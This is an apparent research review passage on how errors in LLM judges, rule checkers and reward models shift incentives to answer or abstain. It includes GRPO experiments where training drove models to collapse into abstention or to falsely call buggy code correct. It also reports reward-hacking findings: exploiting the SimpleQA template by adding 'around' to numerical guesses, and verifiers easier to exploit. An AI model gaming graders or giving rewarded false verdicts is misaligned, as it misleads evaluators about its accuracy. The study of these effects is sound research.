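Researchers need α and β even if they only want to know how accurate a model is. In the example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, and its bias changes direction at a true accuracy of 0.75. Under this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24 because the judge's errors multiply every difference in accuracy by J, which is 0.6 here.

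If the error rates are known, subtracting α from the judged accuracy and dividing by J corrects for them. For the stronger model, (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 recovers the true accuracy of 0.9. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from human-labelled answers. They show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the test set and the labelled set, provided α and β are the same in both.

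The correction doesn't remove the need for trusted labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This condition usually applies when a new model is better than the available judges.

### Rule checkers

Rule checkers for mathematics compare a final answer with the key, and nearly all their errors are false negatives. Huang and colleagues tested three popular checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and all three had precision above 0.99. Average recall was 0.86 but fell to 0.78 on one of the harder datasets. Gupta and Joshi put average recall on mathematics between 0.86 and 0.93. If α is close to 0, that range gives a p* between 0.54 and 0.58 at t = 0.5.

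Error rates are much higher on general science questions, where recall is between 0.35 and 0.58. At a recall of 0.58, p* is 0.86, and when recall is below 0.5, p* is above 1. One of the three checkers that Huang and colleagues tested had a recall of 0.47 on science questions, so a developer who used it on them with a one-point penalty for errors would reward a model for never answering.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sampled four answers to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems and ran them through a rule checker, which rejected 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models then reviewed the rejections, and an answer counted as right only if both models judged it right. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and found one mistake. This confirms that these were real false negatives,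 but it could not reveal others that the two models had missed.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it is not β, but β can be roughly estimated from the sample of about a million answers. If nearly all the accepted answers were right, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers are about a tenth of all right answers. The share would be somewhat higher if many answers failed the format check, since the audit excluded those. An estimate of 10% or slightly more agrees well with the recall figures above.

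The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Answers with more structure, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions, are harder to grade. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which a rule checker disagreed with OpenAI's o3, acting as a reference-based judge, on answers of these kinds. Human labels supported o3 in 94% of them. This is good evidence for trusting o3 when the two disagree, but it doesn't give α or β for either grader, because the sample contains no cases in which they agreed.

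### Model verifiers and reward models

Graders can differ widely in their error rates, and so in how they affect the choice to answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, cited by Gupta and Joshi) gives rates for two graders on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the grader rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

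The third pair of error rates comes from El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. They took correct answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and altered numbers in half of them to make 747 wrong answers and leave 747 right ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. They tested two other reward models in the same way, one of them on programming problems with bugs added to the code. The table gives the break-even confidences calculated from these rates and from those of the legal judge.

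| Grader | Answers | α | β | p* at t = 0.5 | p* at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Language model verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.82 | above 1 (never answer) |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.62 | above 1 (never answer) |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming problems | 53.0% | 23.3% | below 0 (always answer) | 0.93 |
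| Legal judge | Statute questions | 3.2% | 15.0% | 0.57 | 0.88 |

With a one-point penalty for errors (t = 0.5), a model scores best by answering when its confidence is at least 33% under the language model verifier, but at least 82% under AceMath-7B-RM. The 95% interval for AceMath-7B-RM's threshold, p*, is about 77% to 87%, so sampling error doesn't change the direction of its effect. At t = 0.75, all six graders favour abstaining, including the two that encouraged guessing at t = 0.5.

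A larger uncertainty is whether an answer with an altered number resembles a model's own mistakes. A real mistake usually follows from the reasoning before it, while an altered number may contradict it and be easy to catch. The α of 2.0% could therefore be too low for answers from a real model. The reward models' rates also depend on the cut-off the researchers chose for converting a continuous score into a verdict. A lower cut-off would reduce β and raise α.

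Graders of the same type can err in different directions. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model verifiers tend to err by accepting, but AceMath-7B-RM and the legal judge tend to err by rejecting. Gupta and Joshi also report rates for a weak judge that checked replies against lists of criteria. Compared with a panel of leading models, it had an α of 10.3% and a β of 6.8% on medical criteria, and 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. At t = 0.5, these rates give a p* of 0.48 on medical criteria, which is close to neutral, and 0.40 on scientific ones, which encourages guessing.

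### Judges without a reference answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much judges depend on a reference answer. Three analysts labelled 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance, and five of the models then acted as judges. Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement score with the analysts was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on questions it had got wrong. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised the score on the questions it had got wrong only to 0.24, while a human-written reference raised it to 0.67. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a human-written reference raised the score on the questions it had got wrong from 0.07 to 0.57.

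This is a serious weakness for training models to abstain, because the questions on which a model should say "I don't know" are mostly hard, and a judge of similar ability is likely to fail on many of them. A good average score can hide the problem if most test questions are easy. Krumdick and colleagues also removed the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict, so the reported judge scores may be higher than they would be on unfiltered data.

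Agreement scores don't show whether graders are too lenient or too harsh, but other studies suggest that judges without a reference answer are lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on replies to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most replies looking strong in isolation, and varied when the same judge rated the same reply again. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, shows the same tendency in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where it judged a chatbot's replies to students' questions about policy using the documents that the chatbot had retrieved. It gave an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave 1.24, and kappa was only 0.14.

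Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, provide the most detailed measurements. They had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions with known answers, without showing the judges the correct answers. α depended heavily on the ability of the model that wrote the answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At t = 0.5, an α of 0.83 makes every guess worth giving, even one that is certain to be wrong. The researchers found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models build a consistent argument on an early mistake.

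Question difficulty mainly affected β. According to Gupta and Joshi, the judges in this study rejected 0.6% of right answers in the easiest quarter of questions and 49.0% in the hardest. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. In 39.1% of the false negatives on hard questions, the judge had solved the problem incorrectly. If α were 0, p* at t = 0.5 would be 0.50 on the easiest questions and 0.98 on the hardest, so a model would gain by abstaining on hard questions that it can solve.

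For a strong model on hard questions, the two effects work against each other, and the result depends on the size of α. Zhou and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy below 0.5 on hard questions that required reasoning in ordinary language. J is therefore negative on those questions, meaning the judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

### Errors in the answer key

A reference answer helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. For example, one gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, but the area is 3.

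If a grader compares answers perfectly with a key that is wrong on a share k of questions, it rejects every right answer to those questions, so β is about k. The wrong keys affect α less, because there are usually many ways to be wrong and the grader accepts only the one that matches the key. The effect on α grows if the model tends to make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, which is more likely if another language model wrote it. With k = 15/40 and no wrong answers matching the key, p* at t = 0.5 would be 0.80.

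Other datasets have fewer errors, but they are rarely free of them. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of marked steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of questions about databases, 62% had annotation errors. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang needed wrong labels, so they used answers that a checker had marked as wrong. Of these answers, 16.4% were right, and the checker had rejected them because the key was incomplete or because it missed an equivalent form.

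An audit that treats the key as the truth can't detect any of this. GPT-4o labeled each answer for Huang and colleagues by whether it matched the key, so the precision of 0.99 means that accepted answers nearly always match the key. The share that are factually right could be lower.

### Errors that depend on wording

Some graders wrongly reject correct answers more often when the writer is using a second language. Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, tested three open models as graders of students' free-text answers. They used matched pairs of answers, one in standard wording and one in wording typical of a non-native speaker. The most affected grader's false negative rate was 5 percentage points higher on the non-standard version.

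The effect on a single decision is small. With α = 0.05, raising β from 0.10 to 0.15 moves p* at t = 0.5 from 0.53 to 0.56. But the error always falls on the same group. Kamalov and colleagues simulated a tutoring program that chooses exercises based on such grades, and found that it could keep giving the affected students work that was too easy. If a grader had the same bias when marking a model's answers, training would favour abstaining slightly more for some kinds of wording than for others.

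### Correlated errors across judges

Developers sometimes use a panel of judges to reduce errors. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and err independently, a majority vote accepts about 10%, but if they always err on the same answers, the vote still accepts 20%. Real panels fall between these extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent ones.

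*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language model judges with a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. On 92 replies to medical questions that the decision model misgraded, 55.8% of the other judges' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 27.5% expected if errors were independent. The panel's median verdict never beat the best single judge and trailed it by as much as 12.8 points. The comparison slightly favors the best judge because the researchers picked it using the same data, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

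Shared errors also affect audits that use one model to check another. If both models accept the same wrong answer, the audit records a correct acceptance and underestimates α. The main protection is to have people label a random part of the sample, including cases where the models agree.

### What a fixed sample can miss about training

Nearly all of these rates come from a fixed set of answers, but training changes the answers being graded. Zhou and colleagues found large differences in α between weak and strong models, which suggests that α could rise as a model improves, but they did not follow one model through training. Gupta and Joshi treat the same effect as a hypothesis for judges that do have a reference.

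Some direct evidence on β comes from Xu and colleagues, who also reviewed the checker's verdicts while training two models on hard mathematics problems. Wrongly rejected answers reached about 20% of all sampled answers, so β must have been at least that high, compared with roughly 10% in their fixed sample. The problems' difficulty may explain much of the difference. The share of problems with at least one false negative rose to about half by the end of training. That share is cumulative and can only rise, so the increase doesn't show that the checker became less accurate.

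Average error rates can hide differences between subjects and errors concentrated on a few questions. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a faulty set of tests for a programming task accepts the same wrong programs every time.

Audits can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers that contain a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one in 1,000 of a model's wrong answers. An audit of 1,000 wrong answers has a 37% chance of containing no example. Training can then make the phrase common. This may be one reason a grader's accuracy on a fixed sample is a poor guide to training results. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule checker on fixed answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Huang and colleagues found that some verifiers they had tuned for higher accuracy were easier for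 a model to exploit.

The audits also cover only attempted answers, so α and β do not measure how often a grader mistakes "I don't know" for a right or wrong answer.

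## Audits of how graders treat "I don't know" and hedged answers

When "I don't know" has its own payoff, a grader must distinguish right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It can misgrade each in two ways, so six errors are possible. The false negative rate, β, combines the two errors a grader can make on right answers. If wrong answers carry a penalty, a right answer loses points when graded incorrect but only misses out on credit when graded not attempted.

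The table shows whether each error favours answering or abstaining, assuming a right answer scores higher than an abstention and an abstention higher than a wrong answer.

| What the reply really is | Grade: correct | Grade: incorrect | Grade: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | no error | favours abstaining | favours abstaining |
| Wrong answer | favours answering | no error | favours answering |
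| Abstention | favours abstaining | favours answering | no error |

A grader makes abstaining look worse than it is when it accepts a wrong answer, mistakes a wrong answer for an abstention, or mistakes an abstention for a wrong answer. It makes hedging look better than it is when it doesn't penalize a hedged guess that is wrong but still gives credit to one that is right.

Some developers use three-way grades in training. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, train models to abstain on problems with missing information, using a model judge to classify each reply as an abstention, a correct answer or an incorrect answer. On an unsolvable problem, abstaining earns a point in the task part of the reward and answering earns nothing. A hedged answer could also earn the point if the judge misclassified it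 as an abstention.

### The SimpleQA template and its revision

Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA grader is a language model with a long prompt, or template, that explains the three classes mostly through examples. Many of these are answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, with the reference answer "Malia and Sasha". *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the template for a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Both versions contain the boundary cases below, some of which are paraphrased.

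| Boundary case | Example reply | Original grade | Revised grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with doubt | "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" | correct | correct |
| Wrong answer with doubt | It may be James, but check a current source | incorrect | incorrect |
| Half the answer, no doubt | "Malia." | incorrect | incorrect |
| Half the answer, doubt about the rest | "one of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other one" | not attempted | not attempted |
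| Several candidates, no choice | Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | incorrect | not attempted |
| Refusal with a true aside | I can't answer without the web, but he has two children | not attempted | not attempted |
| Refusal with a false aside | I don't know their names, but he has three children | incorrect | incorrect |
| Vague number (reference: 120k) | "around 100k" | not attempted | not attempted |

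Hedging does not change whether a complete guess is graded correct or incorrect. It does help a partial answer, and there is a case for this, since a model that gives one name and says it can't supply the rest has claimed nothing false. Grading is harsher on honest models when they add a false detail. A model that declines to name someone's children but gets the number of children wrong takes the full penalty for a wrong answer, while a bare "I don't know" avoids that penalty.

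Vague numbers may be a loophole. A plain "100k" counts as incorrect, so adding "around" is enough to avoid the penalty. The original template has no example of "around" with the right number, but a grader could reasonably accept such a reply because it contains the reference answer. If it did, adding "around" would protect a wrong numerical guess from the penalty without losing credit for a right one. About 15% of SimpleQA's answers are numbers. At least one model has learned to exploit the template in training, as a later section describes.

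Haas and colleagues changed how lists are graded so that listing guesses would bring no benefit. Under their rule, a reply may mention several candidates but must settle on one, and the grader judges only that one. A list without a choice gets the same grade as an abstention, even if it includes the right answer. The new rule is also more lenient toward replies that weigh candidates before choosing. "Perhaps Malia and Jackie, but more likely Malia and Sasha" should count as correct under the new rule, while the original rule allows hedging only if the reply contains no incorrect information.

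The audit ran the original grader ten times on each reply at a high randomness setting, then examined the replies whose grades varied most to find cases that needed clearer rules. Two of the four recurring patterns concerned whether the model had attempted an answer. In one, the model claimed that the information didn't exist or was hard to find, and in the other, it mildly challenged the question. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department (the reference answer is 7), a model replied that the show never gives an exact number. That reply declines to answer, but it also makes a claim that the reference contradicts. The audit did not measure how common such cases are in ordinary use.

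The other two patterns concerned correctness, and one involved approximate numbers. Haas and colleagues added an accepted range to each numerical reference where one made sense, so an answer of 8,333 is now marked correct when the reference is 8,282. On the same 1,073 questions, this raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%.

Both benchmarks remain available in Inspect Evals' open implementation, *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI uses the revised template but asks models to guess and reports only the share of correct answers. Its scores therefore don't change when the grader labels a wrong answer as an abstention, or the reverse.

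The original template has had only a light check. In what they describe as an informal test, Wei and colleagues read 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted replies and disagreed with the grader on two. If they chose the replies by the grader's grades, as seems likely, the result shows how reliable each grade is, but not how often a real abstention is misgraded. They also found that the grader wrongly rejected 15 of the 1,000 answers from their third annotator, about 1.6% of the right ones. Those answers probably include few of the half-refusals that cause grader errors, because they came from a person filling in short answers.

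### A comparison of three graders

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* includes a more careful audit. Its main grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used Kalai and colleagues' version of the SimpleQA template. A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, regraded 3,000 replies sampled across models and conditions, plus 297 from a human audit. The two graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention in 97.5% of cases. When both classified a reply as an attempt, they agreed on whether it was correct in 98.2% of cases.

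The third grader was a fixed rule that coded a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure" or "I don't know", and otherwise searched the reply for the reference answer or a listed alternative. It agreed with the main grader less often, on 93.8% of abstention codings and 92.9% of correctness verdicts.

To catch mistakes that the two models share, the study also had a person label 300 replies without knowing which model or grader they came from. Anthropic's Claude labelled the same replies separately. The two sets of labels matched on 97.3% of replies, and the person then settled the eight disagreements. On the 240 replies drawn at random, the main grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time, gpt-oss-20b 95.4% and the fixed rule 83.8%. On the other 60, where the main grader and the rule disagreed, the main grader was right 86.7% of the time and the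 rule 10.0%.

Most of the rule's errors seem to come from abstentions that lack a telltale phrase in the first sentence. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.75 without specifying how to word an abstention, both methods counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions. Only the main grader counted another 7.7%, which gave no answer but didn't have the phrase in the first sentence. A further 1.6% had the phrase but went on to give an answer. If the main grader was right about all of these, they account for more than half of the rule's errors on the random sample.

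The difference affects scores. The released version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, averaged −0.27 at t = 0.75 with the main grader's coding of abstentions and −0.54 with the rule's. Both calculations used the same verdicts on the underlying answers. Always abstaining would have scored 0.

The disagreement fell to 0.4% of replies when the prompt told models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Fixed wording makes abstentions easy to recognise, but a developer still has to decide how to grade replies that are neither an answer nor the set phrase. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, which accepts only "IDK" as an abstention, penalises replies that hit the length limit. Under the SimpleQA template, a reply that breaks off before giving an answer can count as an abstention. About a quarter of OLMo 3's unannounced abstentions had broken off in this way.

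### Judges and expressions of doubt

A grader may also mark down an answer because the wording sounds unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this on answers to trivia and search questions that people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to include an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", or one of certainty, and people checked that the result read naturally. Five LLM judges, given the reference answer, then marked all the versions. The table gives the judges' error rates on 844 right and 156 wrong answers from GPT-4, calculated from the reported accuracies.

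| Judge | Right answers rejected, plain | Right answers rejected, with doubt | Wrong answers accepted, plain | Wrong answers accepted, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 52.2% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 8.2% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 26.3% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

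Four of the five judges became stricter on both right and wrong answers when the answer expressed doubt. For GPT-4o, the change would raise the break-even confidence at t = 0.5 from 0.43 to 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo became slightly more lenient. The effect also varied by the source of the answers, with doubt raising GPT-4o's rejection rate for right answers by 19.0 percentage points on GPT-4's answers but 6.6 on those from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Human raters showed almost no such bias. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on answers that expressed doubt, though each group of raters saw only 100 answers.

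Some of the added phrases could be mistaken for refusals. One rewritten answer opens with "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then gives a name. The judges could choose only between correct and incorrect, so a judge that read such a reply as a refusal had to mark it incorrect. If "not attempted" had been an option, some of these replies might have received that grade instead, which penalizes a right answer less.

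The bias was also large when judges compared two replies. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after expressions of doubt were added to the stronger model's replies. In a separate test pairing a right reply with a wrong one, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when the right one expressed doubt.

Preference models show a similar bias towards stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better and attached random confidence scores to them. When a preference model saw the same reply with a score of 7 to 10 and with a score of 0 to 3, it consistently rated the high-confidence version higher. This held even for the worse reply in each pair, where low confidence would have been more appropriate.

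Leng and colleagues then retrained a preference model to favour high confidence on the better replies and low confidence on the worse ones. When they used it to train Llama 3 8B, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 6.4 percentage points smaller than after standard training. This suggests that bias in preference models contributes to overconfidence in the models trained with them.

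In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, most judges also marked answers down slightly for expressing certainty. GPT-4o rejected 1.5 percentage points more correct answers when they contained such an expression. These judges rated answers highest when they included no comment on their own reliability.

More recent evidence is thinner. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) examines language models that score job interviews. When a sensible answer about handling feedback began with "I try to", Llama 3.1 8B gave it a 1, citing a lack of detail. Llama 3.3 70B gave similar answers a 2. But the answers were only a sentence long, so the low scores could be a penalty for tentative wording or a fair response to brevity. Both models also date from 2024. Size is a poor guide to how a current judge would behave, because although larger judges were generally less affected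 in the earlier tests, GPT-4o reacted much more strongly than Llama 3 70B.

### Whether the errors push one way

The experiments on doubtful wording compared only answers with other answers, and none included a plain "I don't know", so they don't show whether a judge that penalizes doubt also penalizes abstention. If a model can choose its wording, it would score better under four of the five judges by stating the same answer without the doubt, however confident it is. The break-even confidence that matters is then the one for plain answers. A model that keeps its hedges would score lower for answering than it should, which would give it more incentive to abstain.

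Errors in recognising abstentions have a more predictable effect, which depends on the penalty for wrong answers. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Mistaking a wrong answer for an abstention, or the reverse, therefore shifts the score by 3 points in favour of answering. Mistaking a right answer for an abstention, or the reverse, shifts it by only 1 point in favour of abstaining. If all four mistakes were equally common, their net effect would favour answering at any t above 0.5 and abstaining at any t below it.

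No one has published a count of how common each grading mistake is. The main grader in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* made about seven errors on a random sample of 240 replies. If all seven were wrong answers mistaken for abstentions, they raised the average score by 0.09 points, which favours answering. If all seven were right answers mistaken for abstentions, they lowered it by 0.03 points, which favours abstaining. The grader's agreement rate would be 97.1% in either case, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

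In that study, correcting each model's score with the human labels lowered the released OLMo 3's score by at least 0.15 points, so the grader may have scored it too high. But the correction rested on 20 replies per model, and a single wrong answer graded as an abstention would be enough to cause a drop that large.

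## Controlled experiments with known payoffs and known error rates

The break-even rule shows which choice earns more points on average, but not whether training leads a model to make it. Researchers can test this most directly when they set the payoffs and know how often the grader errs. Bottman and Oblomkov varied the payoffs and graded attempted answers accurately, while other teams kept the payoffs fixed and added grading errors.

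### A sure payoff against an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov study a choice between a reply that always earns b points and an attempt that earns r points with probability p and otherwise nothing. Suppose k of the n replies in a GRPO group take the sure payoff and the rest are attempts. Subtracting the group's average from each score gives what researchers call the advantage. The expected advantages are

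- for the sure payoff, (n − k)/n × (b − pr)
- for an attempt, k/n × (pr − b).

The two always have opposite signs, and the mix of replies changes only their size. In any group that contains both kinds of reply, training therefore favours attempting on average when the payoff ratio pr/b is above 1, and taking the sure payoff when it is below 1.

"I don't know" is a sure payoff. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, adding λ to all three leaves the choice unchanged and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. Setting pr equal to b gives the penalty at which abstention should take over:

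λ* = p/(1 − p).

The payoff ratio is then p/t, where t = λ/(1 + λ) is the required confidence.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 100 steps on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempted answers were right, so λ* was 2.34.

| Penalty λ | Required confidence t | Payoff ratio p/t | Runs | Abstentions on 500 new problems |
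|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 2 | 99% or more |

The model abstained on 2% of the new problems before training. At a ratio of 0.78, the model collapsed to answering "I don't know" in both runs. The run at 0.94 did not collapse, although it was expected to, because the model's accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more reward than abstaining. At the highest penalty, answering needed 90% accuracy to earn more, but accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering.

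In these runs, the model's behaviour matched the rule for the average problem but not for each individual problem. At the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. At the two lowest penalties, it answered most of the problems on which its success rate was below t. The run at 0.94 was slightly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the others. If a small change moves the threshold past the model's average accuracy, the model may therefore switch between answering and abstaining on nearly every question.

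### Extending the result to a noisy grader

The comparison can be extended to a grader that makes random errors by replacing p with q, the probability that the grader accepts the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this extension, which is inferred from the algebra. Abstaining should then become the better choice once the penalty exceeds q/(1 − q), and the payoff ratio becomes q/t.

With the lenient grader from earlier sections (α = 0.20, β = 0.05), the GSM8K model would start with q = 0.73, and the critical penalty would rise from 2.34 to 2.65. With the reward model AceMath-7B-RM as the grader (α = 0.02, β = 0.39), q would start at 0.43 and the critical penalty would fall to 0.76. The run at t = 0.65, which kept answering, would have had a starting ratio of 0.66 with AceMath-7B-RM, below the 0.78 at which both runs collapsed. Higher accuracy couldn't prevent the collapse, because AceMath-7B-RM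 would accept only 61% of answers even from a model that was always right.

### Runs that pay for a false claim

The code experiments reverse the roles by giving the sure payoff to a claim that can be false. The model reads a Python function and its specification, then either calls the function correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. Running the function can confirm such an input, but no set of tests can prove a program correct. The model therefore receives 0.3 points whenever it calls a program correct. Half the programs contain a bug, and rewarding the model for calling those correct is a deliberate false positive, so α is in effect 1 for the claim "correct".

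Bottman and Oblomkov trained two models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coder and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. At the start, the coder found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts and Phi in 70.8%. At a payoff ratio of 0.95, the share of buggy programs that the models called buggy fell from about two thirds to 0% for the coder and 3% for Phi. At a ratio of 2, the share ended at 74% for the coder and 66% for Phi. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's share fell to 0% and was back up to 39% after 100 steps, while Phi's fell to 7% and reached 49% after 200.

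The third task was a logic puzzle about whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The paper covers seven conditions, counting different starting models and difficulty levels separately. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed in any condition. In six conditions, the researchers found both a ratio at which every run collapsed and a higher one at which every run survived. The interval between the two contained 1 in four conditions and lay below 1 in the other two, including GSM8K. Comparing the starting ratio with 1 therefore predicts fairly well whether a run will collapse. However, the evidence comes from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the interval endpoints rest on a single run.

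### Success rates that rise during training

Training with an accurate checker raises the success rate of attempts, so a run that starts slightly below the threshold can cross it if the model doesn't stop attempting first. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. To show that improvement caused the crossing, they compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate.

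In the logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts fell in all four runs under the checker, to 6% in one run, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate of their attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, which brought the ratio above 1. In all four lottery runs, the share of honest verdicts ended at 1% or less.

The lottery amounts to a grader with α = 0.77, β = 0.23 and J = 0. Of these experiments, it comes closest to testing a noisy grader against a sure payoff. Although the lottery's verdicts carried no information about correctness, the model kept attempting answers in the two lottery runs with ratios above 1, while all nine lottery runs with ratios below 1 collapsed. This fits the prediction that the acceptance rate determines whether a model attempts an answer. But the researchers set the acceptance rate equal to the model's success rate, so the runs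 don't test cases where q and p differ.

Random errors also reduce the benefit of improving accuracy. When a model's accuracy rises by 10 points, its acceptance rate rises by only 10 × J points, or 5 points if J = 0.5. This too is an inference from the formula for q.

### Spillover from other questions

The comparison of pr with b treats each question separately, but an update on one question also changes the answers to others. In the code task, "correct" is the right verdict on half of the programs. Training the model to give it there also makes it more likely to give that verdict on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, honesty rises in a given step only if

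p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the push from the correct programs. They estimated from the models' gradients that, for the coder, an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy programs about 0.9 times as far as an update on another buggy program does. For Phi, the two updates move it about equally far. The payoff ratio would therefore have to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As the model's verdicts on the correct programs settle, κ shrinks and the threshold returns towards 1. This explains why honesty first fell and then climbed in the runs with a ratio of 1.25.

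Training without correct programs supported this account. At the same ratio of 1.25, the coder labeled 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But after 30 steps it also labeled every correct program buggy. Rewarding bug detection too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs labeled correct fell from 80% to 45% for the coder and from 74% to 52% for Phi.

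The GSM8K runs had no such second group, because every problem has an answer. A training set that also includes unanswerable questions would have one, since "I don't know" is the right reply to those. The same analysis suggests that rewarding this reply would at first push the model to abstain on answerable questions too, even at penalties below λ*. By the same reasoning, a grader's errors in one subject could change how often a model abstains in another.

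### Division by the group's standard deviation

The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to groups whose scores are close together. Bottman and Oblomkov leave this step out, but they calculated its effect on the logic puzzles, using measured success rates for about 1,000 of them. The threshold would move from a payoff ratio of about 1 to 0.77, where the payoff for a successful attempt equals the sure payoff. Just above 0.77, the scores in a group whose attempts all succeed differ only slightly, and dividing by their small spread turns the difference into a strong push towards attempting. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train any model this way, so the prediction is untested.

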